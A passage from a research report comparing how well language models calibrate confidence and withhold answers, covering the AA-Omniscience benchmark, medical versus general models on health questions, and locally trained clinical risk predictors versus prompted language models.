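The paper also gives a procedure for achieving it. A program searches for a group and a confidence level at which accuracy differs from confidence by more than α. It shifts the confidence of those answers to close the gap, then searches again, because the shift may have disturbed another group that shares some of the questions. Each shift lowers the average squared error (the Brier score) by the square of the gap times the share of answers affected. The score cannot fall below zero, so the search must end. In the hospital's example, the score starts at 0.160. Each of the two corrections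 closes a gap of 0.15 on half the answers, which lowers the score by 0.15² × 0.5, or about 0.011. After both corrections, the score is 0.1375.

The guarantee covers only the groups on the list. A model multicalibrated over medicine and law can still be overconfident in one medical specialty and underconfident in another. Ordinary training on many fields does not provide this guarantee, because it includes no step that checks confidence field by field.

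### A test of withheld answers in 42 topics

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark that separates results by field. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has a short, exact answer. For example, one asks which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case.

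The models have no search tool, and the prompt tells them that it is better to admit not knowing than to answer wrongly. Another model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Writing c, p, i and a for the number of responses of each kind, the two main measures are

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

confabulation rate = i / (p + i + a).

The index subtracts a point for each wrong answer and ignores withheld answers. In the scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed, a one-point penalty corresponds to a confidence target of 50%, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. The confabulation rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong, partly right and withheld answers. Neither formula uses a confidence score. Jackson and colleagues describe the results in terms of calibration, but the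 test measures only whether a model answers or declines, so a model could do well on it and still attach misleading percentages to its answers.

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth, a weakness of the index that Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

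Scores have risen considerably since. In October 2026 the company introduced version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. Artificial Analysis says it removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already made public, added new ones and corrected others, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. The live results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks two even newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, first and second on accuracy alone.

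The table below breaks down the published scores and rates further. The share of wrong answers, the last column, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the confabulation rate of Claude Fable 5.1 are calculated from the published figures and are approximate because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partly right | Confabulation rate | Wrong answers per 100 right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
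| **November 2025, original questions** | | | | | |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 46 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 50 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58 |
| **October 2026, version 1.1** | | | | | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21 |
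| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's ranking depends heavily on the denominator. It had the lowest confabulation rate of 2025 because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. But it got so few questions right that the answers it did give were wrong more often than those of any other model in the table. A doctor who reads only the answers a system gives would have found it the least reliable of the eight, although the test questions were far harder than most that doctors ask.

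The ranking also depends on the penalty for errors. A hospital that wants answers only when the model is at least 90% sure should deduct nine points for each error. Under that rule, Gemini 4 Argon scores about 29 and overtakes Gemini 4 Carbon at about 16, while Claude Opus 5.5 falls to about −91. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 would come first. This rescoring is only a rough guide because the prompt did not state the penalty, and the models might have declined to answer more often if it had.

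### Leaders differ by field

Jackson and colleagues found that no model led in all six domains in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus was first in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 was first in business, and Grok 4 was first in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Lower-ranked models also varied by domain. Grok 4 Fast, for example, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital that chose the model with the highest overall score would not have chosen Grok 4, the leader in health.

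These rankings use the index, which combines knowledge with willingness to decline. Grok 4 may have led in health because it knew more medical facts, because it declined more often when it didn't know the answer, or both. The live page colours each domain's scores on a scale from the lowest in that domain to the highest, so the colours show which model scored best in a field but not whether that model is reliable there.

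Finer comparisons are based on few questions. Version 1.1 averages about 71 per topic. If a model gets half of them right, its confabulation rate for that topic is calculated from about 36 responses, and chance alone will typically shift a rate near 50% by 8 points. Jackson and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions about single domains from the public questions, which numbered only 600 in the original release.

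All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. The developers chose the questions partly because current models found them hard, so the confabulation rates are probably higher than a hospital would see on routine queries. Jackson and colleagues add that GPT-5's role in writing the questions might favour models from the same family. GPT-5 itself still had a high confabulation rate.

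### Larger models know more but don't reliably decline more

Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published parameter counts, larger ones got clearly more questions right but did not consistently confabulate less. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the Artificial Analysis article that launched the test, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which scored higher on the index than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its confabulation rate was 51%, one of the lowest at the time. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with only 9 billion parameters, also beat models of similar or greater size.

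The gap was even wider in June 2026. A personal blog post, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), copied figures from the live page for two large open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a confabulation rate of 94%, and GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, had a rate of 28%. The post attributes high rates to training on large volumes of factual text but includes no experiment to support this, and the two models come from different developers and differ in far more than size or data.

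Successive models from one developer make a somewhat cleaner comparison, and their confabulation rates have both risen and fallen as knowledge grew. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by 8 points between those two models, while the confabulation rate fell from 60% to 54%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by 10 points from Google's Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, while the confabulation rate rose from 4% to 11%. Per 100 questions, Carbon gave about 10 more right answers than Argon and between two and three more wrong ones. That tradeoff is good for a student revising for an exam, but possibly bad for a pharmacist checking a dose.

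The two Gemini models and two Claude models in the October comparison are all general models, yet their confabulation rates range from 4% to about 69%. A hospital therefore can't reliably predict how often a model will guess from its broad training alone. Results on health questions from the exact version the hospital plans to install would be far more informative.

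## Are specialist language models better calibrated in their own field?

Medical language models have no consistent calibration advantage over general models on medical questions. Some are better calibrated than a comparable general model and others are worse, and the ranking can depend on how researchers measure confidence. The largest reported gaps favour general models, but in those comparisons the general models were often also newer, larger or built on a different base. These results may not hold in law, finance or programming.

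### The same model with and without medical training

In the closest comparison, Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's general model with 8 billion parameters, against UltraMedical, a medical version of the same model. Size and architecture can't explain a difference between the two models because they are the same in both.

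Both models took two tests built from terms in hospital records. One test gave a term, such as "aorta", in its context and asked for the right definition out of five. The other asked whether a term was medical jargon, which the prompt defined as terms a layperson would probably not understand.

| Test | Questions | General Llama | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a definition | 1,495 | 76.1% right | 74.1% right |
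| Identifying jargon | 2,990 | 58.8% right | 53.1% right |

The difference on definitions could be due to chance, but the difference on jargon is too large to be. When Keng and Sun reworded the prompts, the general model stayed ahead every time, though its lead on definitions was once only 0.3 points.

The study took each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the answer letters and plotted it against accuracy. On both tests, the general model's confidence was closer to its accuracy. UltraMedical was overconfident, and in the high-confidence groups its accuracy was lower than its confidence. A hospital that used these probabilities to decide which answers a doctor should check would probably miss more errors from UltraMedical than from the general model.

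### General overconfidence or a bias towards "jargon"?

On the jargon test, the two models disagreed on 565 terms, and in 563 of those cases UltraMedical labelled the term jargon while the general model did not. UltraMedical was wrong on 368 of the 565, and 367 of its errors were false positives, on words such as "elevated", "consumption" and "vaccination". The general model was wrong on the other 197, nearly always because it missed a specialised meaning, such as "dressings" for wound coverings.

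UltraMedical was also more confident than the general model when it was wrong. With two options, a model's confidence is 1 / (1 + e^−g), where g is the gap between the two options' scores. The gap averaged 3.04 across UltraMedical's 368 errors, which corresponds to a confidence of about 95%, and 1.64 across the general model's 197 errors, which corresponds to about 84%.

A model that added a fixed bonus to the score for "jargon" would produce much the same pattern, even if it ranked the terms as well as before. Developers could correct this bias by subtracting the bonus. Temperature scaling would lower the model's confidence but leave the errors in place, because it doesn't change which score is higher.

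Some of the 367 false positives may not be real errors. Every term in the test, including those labelled non-jargon, came from a list of words experts had marked as hard for readers with at most a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun's software moved a term to the non-jargon group if its medical definition resembled an everyday dictionary definition. But a word can mean the same thing inside and outside medicine and still be hard for many readers. Disputable labels might also help explain why neither model did much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

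The definitions test is therefore better evidence of general overconfidence. A bias towards calling terms jargon can't affect the choice among five definitions, yet UltraMedical was overconfident there too. The two models were also almost equally accurate on that test, so most of the difference in calibration must come from their confidence. Most likely, UltraMedical is somewhat overconfident in general and also has a strong bias on the jargon question.

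Keng and Sun also looked for the cause inside the models. They split the score of each answer option into direct contributions from 1,056 components:

score = Σ wⱼ × cⱼ,

where cⱼ is the contribution of component j, and each weight wⱼ is 1 in the unmodified model. The same four components were the most accurate on definitions in both models. Removing the top 20 reduced both models to guessing, and removing the components that ranked highest in one model did similar damage to the other. Medical training therefore doesn't seem to have moved the relevant knowledge to new places. It changed how strongly existing components push towards one answer.

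To check this, Keng and Sun froze the models and fitted new weights on separate training questions. UltraMedical's accuracy on jargon rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, mainly because it made fewer false positives. The general model's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 57.8%. The new weights almost switched off two of UltraMedical's components that favoured "jargon", and the model then stopped classifying "tablet" as jargon. Those components are also among the most useful for choosing definitions, so a developer could not safely switch them off for every task. The method also misses indirect effects, in which one component changes the input to later ones.

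One pair can't establish what medical training does in general. The overconfidence could have come from UltraMedical's particular data or training procedure. Keng and Sun tried to train a controlled version of their own, but the models were not reliable enough to use.

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same pair by showing each model a medical question with an answer and asking whether the answer was a confabulation. UltraMedical caught about 59% of the false answers and the general model about 39% (calculated from the published scores), but a larger share of UltraMedical's alarms were false. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines both kinds of error, UltraMedical got 0.619 and the general model 0.522. UltraMedical flagged items more readily, as it did in the jargon test, but here that improved its score. When the prompt included the relevant medical background, the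 general model scored higher, at 0.797 to UltraMedical's 0.773.

### Cases where medical models did better

A medical model can also be less overconfident than the general model it was made from. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2026) compared three such pairs on yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee can help with weight loss. They gave the models web pages that were correct, incorrect or a mixture of the two.

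| General model → medical model | No document | Correct document | Incorrect document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → Meditron3-8B | 77.9% → 82.4% | 70.0% → 91.1% | 37.8% → 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% → 83.8% | 76.7% → 87.6% | 54.7% → 41.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct → BioMed-Llama-3.2-1B | 38.3% → 33.8% | 28.6% → 48.3% | 26.0% → 35.2% |

All three medical models made better use of a correct document. Two of the three also resisted an incorrect one better, Meditron3-8B by 23 points. An incorrect document misled Meditron3-8B on 31.9% of the questions it had answered correctly on its own, compared with 58.7% for the general Llama.

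Meditron3-8B's confidence also responded to the evidence, rising with a correct document and falling with an incorrect one, while the general Llama's stayed near 100% whatever document it received. Asked whether cell phones can cause cancer, both models correctly answered no, the general Llama with 72% confidence and Meditron3-8B with 74%. When given an incorrect document, the general Llama switched to yes with 87% confidence, while Meditron3-8B still answered no but with its confidence down to 59%.

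Zhang and colleagues report no ECE, but their figures put rough limits on each model's overconfidence. When given an incorrect document, the general Llama was right 37.8% of the time with confidence mostly near 100%, so it was overconfident by perhaps 50 to 60 points. Meditron3-8B was right 60.8% of the time, so it was overconfident by at most about 39 points on average. It was still poorly calibrated, but clearly less so than the general model.

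The 920 test items reuse only 81 questions, so they provide less independent evidence for this result than 920 separate questions would. The Qwen pair shows the opposite effect with incorrect documents. All three general models also did worse with a correct document than with none, which suggests that they struggled with the format or length of the pages (2,347 words on average). Part of Meditron3-8B's advantage may therefore come from handling long documents better. GPT-4o, a larger general model, scored higher than Meditron3-8B with correct documents (97.5%) and incorrect ones (64.5%), but not without a document (77.5%).

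### Eleven specialties and two kinds of measurement

Testoni and Calixto compared a wider set of ten open models, two of them biomedical, on 1,810 questions from eleven specialties. They measured confidence by the agreement among ten answers to the same question. The table compares each biomedical model with a general model of the same size.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (general) | 58.3% | 0.048 | 0.806 |
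| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 66.6% | 0.030 | 0.781 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (general) | 78.4% | 0.040 | 0.873 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (biomedical) | 69.9% | 0.093 | 0.856 |

The smaller biomedical model is slightly better calibrated than its general counterpart, and the larger one is worse calibrated than its counterpart. On a test of this size, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of roughly 0.02 by chance, so the difference between the two small models could easily be due to chance. The difference between the large models is more convincing. At both sizes, the general model has the higher AUROC, so its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones somewhat better.

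Accuracy may explain part of the calibration result, because at each size the more accurate model is also better calibrated. The models are also not true matched pairs, because both biomedical models come from Llama 3 and the general models in the table come from the later Llama 3.1 series.

The results also vary by specialty. OpenBioLLM-70B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-70B in four of the eleven specialties, including biomedical engineering and neurology, but never by more than 1.2 points. It was about 7 points less accurate in paediatrics and in obstetrics and gynaecology. On questions about medical procedures and operations, it was the most accurate of all ten models, at 71.5%, but had the worst calibration and discrimination.

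Testoni and Calixto also tried conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer and its confidence with a set of possible answers. The user chooses what share of the sets should contain the right answer, here 90%. Software samples answers from the model, 20 per question in this study, and uses questions with known answers to decide which options belong in the set. A doctor might see "appendicitis" alone for a clear case, and "appendicitis or ovarian torsion" for a doubtful one. The sets are judged by how many contain the right answer and how many options they hold on average.

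| Model | Sets that contain the right answer | Average options per set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B (general) | 85.5% | 1.08 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (biomedical) | 90.1% | 1.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B (general, trained to reason) | 93.8% | 1.18 |

By this measure, OpenBioLLM-70B does better than Llama-3.1-70B, the reverse of the ECE result. Llama-3.1-70B usually offered a single option and missed the target in all six specialties in this part of the study. OpenBioLLM-70B reached the target overall, partly by listing more options, which leaves the doctor with more to sort out. It still fell short in infectious diseases (86.2%) and on questions about definitions (86.7%). DeepSeek-R1-70B included the right answer more often than OpenBioLLM-70B while listing fewer options, so a model doesn't need medical training to beat Llama-3.1-70B on this measure.

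A user can also correct some of these differences after training. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that two open models were strongly overconfident on medical exam questions, and that temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error. Testoni and Calixto applied no such correction. Applying one might reduce OpenBioLLM-70B's higher ECE considerably, but it would not change the model's lower AUROC.

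### How size, age and base model distort comparisons

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest gap between specialist and general models. It compared seven general models with four medical ones on medical tasks. The median share of answers free of confabulation was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Of the 28 possible pairings of a general model with a medical one, the general model did better in 27 (Mann-Whitney U = 27). If model type were unrelated to performance, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 1.2% of the time (4 of the 330 ways to assign the labels).

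Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test can't show which difference between the groups is responsible. Kim and colleagues credit the reasoning ability and broad knowledge that general models gain from large-scale pretraining. Their experiments offer some support, since asking models to reason step by step reduced confabulation. However, a medical model can also learn to reason, and the general models had other advantages.

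An earlier version of the paper compared recent commercial models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, with medical models that included Meditron and MedAlpaca, both from 2023. Its discussion grouped the medical models with the older systems. The current version includes MedGemma, a newer medical model from Google, so the medical models are no longer all old. But MedGemma is probably much smaller than the leading commercial models.

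*Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of comparison model matters. One of the medical models tested, Med42-70B, which is based on Llama 2, solved 56.5% of 347 case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

| General opponent of Med42-70B | Opponent's accuracy | Result for the specialist |
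|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B (same generation and size) | 43.5% | 13 points ahead |
| Llama 3, 8B (newer, much smaller) | 64.3% | 8 points behind |
| Llama 3, 70B (newer, same size) | 74.6% | 18 points behind |

Medical training seems successful when Med42-70B is compared with models of its own generation, but unsuccessful when it is compared with the next generation, even with a model that has about a ninth of its parameters. Size also matters within a specialist family. OpenBioLLM-8B solved only 30% of the cases, 34 percentage points fewer than Llama 3 8B, while OpenBioLLM-70B and Llama 3 70B solved nearly the same share.

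Those figures measure accuracy, but calibration also varies with size and age among general models. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of six commercial models on 2,000 medical exam questions. The ECE was 0.127 for GPT-4o, 0.063 for its successor GPT-5, and 0.092 for GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 series. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is slightly larger than the difference between the two 70B models in Testoni and Calixto's test, though the studies measured confidence differently. A comparison between an old specialist and a new general model could therefore show a large calibration gap even if medical training had no effect.

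*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI models on distinguishing probable Alzheimer's-type impairment from impairment related to depression. Newer or nominally stronger models were not necessarily better at giving right diagnoses higher confidence than wrong ones. We therefore can't correct for a specialist model's age simply by assuming that a newer specialist would have reported its confidence better.

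Models that answer questions about medical images have the same problem. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, asked four of them to state their confidence on 1,179 questions about scans and other images. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, had an average ECE of 44.28%, compared with 27.68% for the general model Molmo. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning on medical data may damage calibration.

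But LLaVA-Med and Molmo have different base models. LLaVA-NeXT is a closer comparison because it is a general model that, like LLaVA-Med, uses the language model Mistral-7B. Its ECE was 32.70%, which reduces the gap from about 17 points to 12. The two models are still not a matched pair, because LLaVA-NeXT is an upgraded design, not the model LLaVA-Med was built from. The remaining gap could also reflect differences in accuracy.

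The fourth model, MedVLM-R1, is also a medical model, but its developers used reinforcement learning, and its ECE was 25.62%, the lowest of the four. Du and colleagues tried four ways of obtaining confidence scores. Each time, LLaVA-Med had the highest reported average calibration error and MedVLM-R1 the lowest, with both general models in between. The two medical models differ more from each other than the two general models do, so whether a model is medical is a poor predictor of its calibration in this group. When the models were simply asked for their confidence, none of the four produced scores that reliably separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.56.

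The size of the gap also depended on how the request was worded. When Du and colleagues asked for several guesses with a probability for each, Molmo's ECE rose to 39.68%, close to LLaVA-Med's 42.65%. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that every general model it covered was overconfident on medical images, and that larger models were no better.

An unmatched comparison can still help a hospital choose among finished products. If a general model confabulates less than the available medical ones, the hospital benefits from choosing it, whether the reason is breadth, size or age. But the comparison doesn't show that medical training caused the difference, or that a new specialist built on the same general model would be worse.

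### Questions with no right answer

Calibration scores come mostly from questions that have an answer, but a hospital also needs to know how a model responds when a question has none. MetaMedQA, which Griot and colleagues published in 2025, tests this. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it has 1,373 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable or about fictional medicine, and adds the options "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer" to each.

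Medical knowledge does not seem to be enough to make a model answer "I don't know" when it should. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6% of the answerable questions correctly, but it chose "I don't know" for only 8.6% of the 162 questions where that was the right choice. Another model, Jev, chose it for 10.5%. Jev also gave a specific medical answer to 52 of 100 questions about an organ that does not exist.

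These low rates depend heavily on the prompts, which did not warn that some questions might be unanswerable. In Griot and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of unanswerable questions with a basic prompt and for 44% to 52% with prompts that included a warning. A fair comparison between a medical model and a general model would need identical prompts, because one sentence of warning can affect these rates more than the differences in training described so far.

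In *MedHallu*, Pandit and colleagues let both UltraMedical and its general counterpart, a Llama model, reply "not sure". UltraMedical withheld judgement far more often, giving a definite answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the general Llama. But it didn't withhold judgement on the right cases. If a model declines its most doubtful cases, the alarms it still raises should be more reliable. When the models could reply "not sure", the general Llama's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, rose from 86.0% to 90.4%, while UltraMedical's fell from 56.4% to 49.1%.

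Pandit and colleagues conclude that medical models rarely choose "not sure". BioMistral-7B and OpenBioLLM-8B, two of the three medical models that had the option, gave definite answers more than 99% of the time. But the rate of definite answers among general models ranged from 27.9% for Qwen2.5-14B to 98.4% for GPT-4o-mini. These differences among general models were much larger than any typical difference between the two groups, and one medical model, UltraMedical, declined to answer more often than its general counterpart.

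Dorfner and colleagues also tested another form of abstention, recognising when a long patient record doesn't contain the requested information. OpenBioLLM-70B did worse than the general model it came from. Of two medical models built from Mistral-7B-Instruct, BioMistral-7B was worse than its parent at recognising missing information, and JSL-MedMNX-7B was better. Since the parent and the field were the same, the difference must come from how their developers trained them, for example whether the training examples included questions that the text could not answer.

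### The comparisons side by side

The table separates true matched pairs from looser comparisons. Where it gives two figures, the specialist's comes first.

| Study | Base models | Match in size and age | Measure of confidence or abstention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keng and Sun | Llama-3.1-8B | Matched pair | Token probability | General model better calibrated on both tests |
| Pandit and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Matched pair | "Not sure" option | Specialist declined more often but less selectively |
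| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-1B | Three matched pairs | Token probability | Two of three specialists resisted incorrect documents better; Meditron3-8B also adjusted its confidence |
| Dorfner and colleagues | Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B | Three matched pairs | Recognising missing information | Two specialists worse than their parents, one better |
| Testoni and Calixto, 8B models | Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 | Same size, general model newer | Agreement among answers | ECE 0.030 and 0.048: little difference |
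| Testoni and Calixto, 70B models | Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 | Same size, general model newer | Agreement; conformal sets | ECE 0.093 and 0.040, but right answer in 90.1% and 85.5% of sets |
| Du and colleagues | Several image models | No parent and child; two share Mistral-7B | Stated confidence | One specialist worst calibrated of four, the other best |
| Kim and colleagues | Seven general and four medical models | Not matched | None; share of answers without confabulation | Medians of 51.3% and 76.6% |

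## Are models built for one prediction task better calibrated?

A hospital may also want to estimate a patient's chance of being readmitted within 30 days of discharge. It can prompt a general language model, or train a small model on its own records to predict only readmission. On the hospital's own patients, the small model is usually much better calibrated than a language model given only a prompt. Most of the advantage comes from training on recorded outcomes from the same population. Narrowness itself seems to matter little, because models trained on the outcomes of several tasks can also be well calibrated.

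For these predictors, confidence is the probability that an event will happen, not that an answer is right. Even a perfect model would give many patients intermediate risks, because people with identical records can have different outcomes. An exam question has one right answer, so a model that can reliably answer it should be nearly certain.

### Why the true probability scores best

Developers usually train such predictors to minimise log loss or the Brier score. Suppose a patient's true chance of readmission is 0.3 and the model forecasts q. The squared error is (1 − q)² if the patient returns and q² if not, so the expected Brier score is

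0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q² = (q − 0.3)² + 0.21.

If a patient has a 30% chance of returning, the expected squared error of a forecast q is (q − 0.3)² + 0.21, which is lowest at q = 0.3. The 0.21 comes from chance, and no forecast can remove it. Log loss is −ln q if the patient returns and −ln(1 − q) if not. The slope of its expected value is −0.3/q + 0.7/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.3, so expected log loss is lowest there too. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if its expected loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. Absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, is not proper.

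| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 (true) | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 1.64 | 0.66 |

Training on absolute error would push this patient's forecast to zero. Grading forecasts as right or wrong with a cut-off at 50% would give every forecast below 50% the same score.

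The training data contain only outcomes, never the 0.3 itself, and no real model can represent every pattern in them. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) therefore relies on a weaker condition than having an ideal model. It proves that a model is close to calibrated, in a technical sense, if no smooth adjustment of its outputs would reduce a proper loss by much. For example, if a model predicts 0.5 for a group of patients of whom 30% return, changing that output to 0.3 would lower the group's Brier score by 0.04. A well-trained network has plausibly made such easy corrections already.

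Developers can undo a model's calibration by changing the mix of training cases. If 10% of patients die and developers duplicate those patients' records until deaths make up half the data, the model learns odds of death nine times too high, so a true risk of 30% becomes about 79%. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* reports systematic overestimation of risk after aggressive rebalancing of this kind, although its test set contained only 13 deaths.

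Calibration can also vary widely among predictors built for the same task. In *Dynamic evolution of readmission risk factors across short-, medium-, and long-term horizons*, two models of readmission in diabetes ranked validation patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.690. But their Brier scores were 0.022 and 0.217, and most of that difference must come from the level of their predicted risks.

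### Comparisons with general language models

In an early large comparison, *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) asked 17 language models whether a person earned more than $50,000, given ten facts from US census data, such as age and place of birth. They tested the models on 160,000 people and trained two conventional predictors on 1.5 million others from the same data. The predictors were logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

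XGBoost's ECE rounded to 0.00, and logistic regression's was 0.03. The language models ranged from 0.14 to 0.63 when the researchers read probabilities from the multiple-choice answers. Most of them still ranked people better than logistic regression did, so their predictions were informative even though the probabilities were poorly calibrated. Asking for a number instead improved calibration for many of them. GPT-4o mini's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05, close to that of logistic regression.

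Language models are also miscalibrated on tasks other than predicting income. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 31 datasets from medicine, finance and other fields. The median expected calibration error was 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B. In many datasets, nearly all of a model's predicted probabilities were too high, or nearly all were too low. Predictions with probabilities near 0 or 1 were still right more often than less extreme ones, so the probabilities could help a user decide which predictions to discard.

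*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with boosted trees trained on local hospital records. The two tasks were to predict whether a patient would be discharged within 24 hours, with a dataset of 28,880 records, and whether a patient would be transferred to intensive care in the same period, with 393,576 records. The language models made predictions for 1,500 randomly chosen cases from each dataset.

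| Model | Discharge: AUROC | Discharge: Brier score | Intensive care: AUROC | Intensive care: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| Boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |

GPT-4's Brier score on discharge was no better than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for every patient always gets. GPT-3.5 had a low Brier score on intensive care, which is good, even though its ranking of patients was close to guessing. When an event is rare, a model can get a low score by giving nearly everyone a low risk. The calibration curves were clearer evidence, because the boosted trees followed the ideal line almost exactly and both language models were far from it.

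Those models are old, but the gap persists in newer small ones. *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a general 9-billion-parameter model, on records from one American hospital and compared it with XGBoost trained on at most 1,000 local cases for each outcome.

| Outcome | How common | AUROC, Qwen / XGBoost | ECE, Qwen / XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 2.6% | 0.899 / 0.902 | 0.43 / 0.01 |
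| Readmission within 30 days | 20.5% | 0.650 / 0.684 | 0.37 / 0.05 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 22.9% | 0.664 / 0.719 | 0.35 / 0.06 |
| Admission, predicted at triage | 37.9% | 0.756 / 0.809 | 0.22 / 0.04 |
| Admission, predicted two hours after arrival | 44.9% | 0.769 / 0.824 | 0.14 / 0.04 |

Qwen ranked patients by risk of death about as well as XGBoost did, but its probabilities were far off. Its calibration error shrank steadily as outcomes became more common, as one would expect from a model without information about local rates. On two sets of medical exam questions, however, its ECE was only 0.05, so good calibration on exams is poor evidence that a model's risk estimates for patients are reliable.

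Neither model distinguished very well between patients who were readmitted and those who weren't. *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine* reports that readmission models usually have an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.70, so even a calibrated model will assign most patients a predicted risk near the average.

Larger general models do better, but in *TRIAGE* (2026) a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on the outcomes, was still better calibrated than OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The smaller model had an ECE of 0.044 for deaths in hospital and 0.039 for sepsis within six hours, compared with 0.085 and 0.161 for GPT-5.1. The researchers could not test GPT-5.1 on their other three datasets because the data licence forbids sending those records to outside AI services. Such rules help explain why the strongest commercial models are rarely tested on patient records.

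*ClinicRealm* challenges the assumption that language models still trail locally trained predictors. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* found that GPT-based models ranked patients about as well as an established clinical score, but this doesn't show that the models were well calibrated. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, language models' mortality predictions for patients with brain haemorrhage varied substantially with the prompting strategy.

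### Local outcomes matter more than a narrow task

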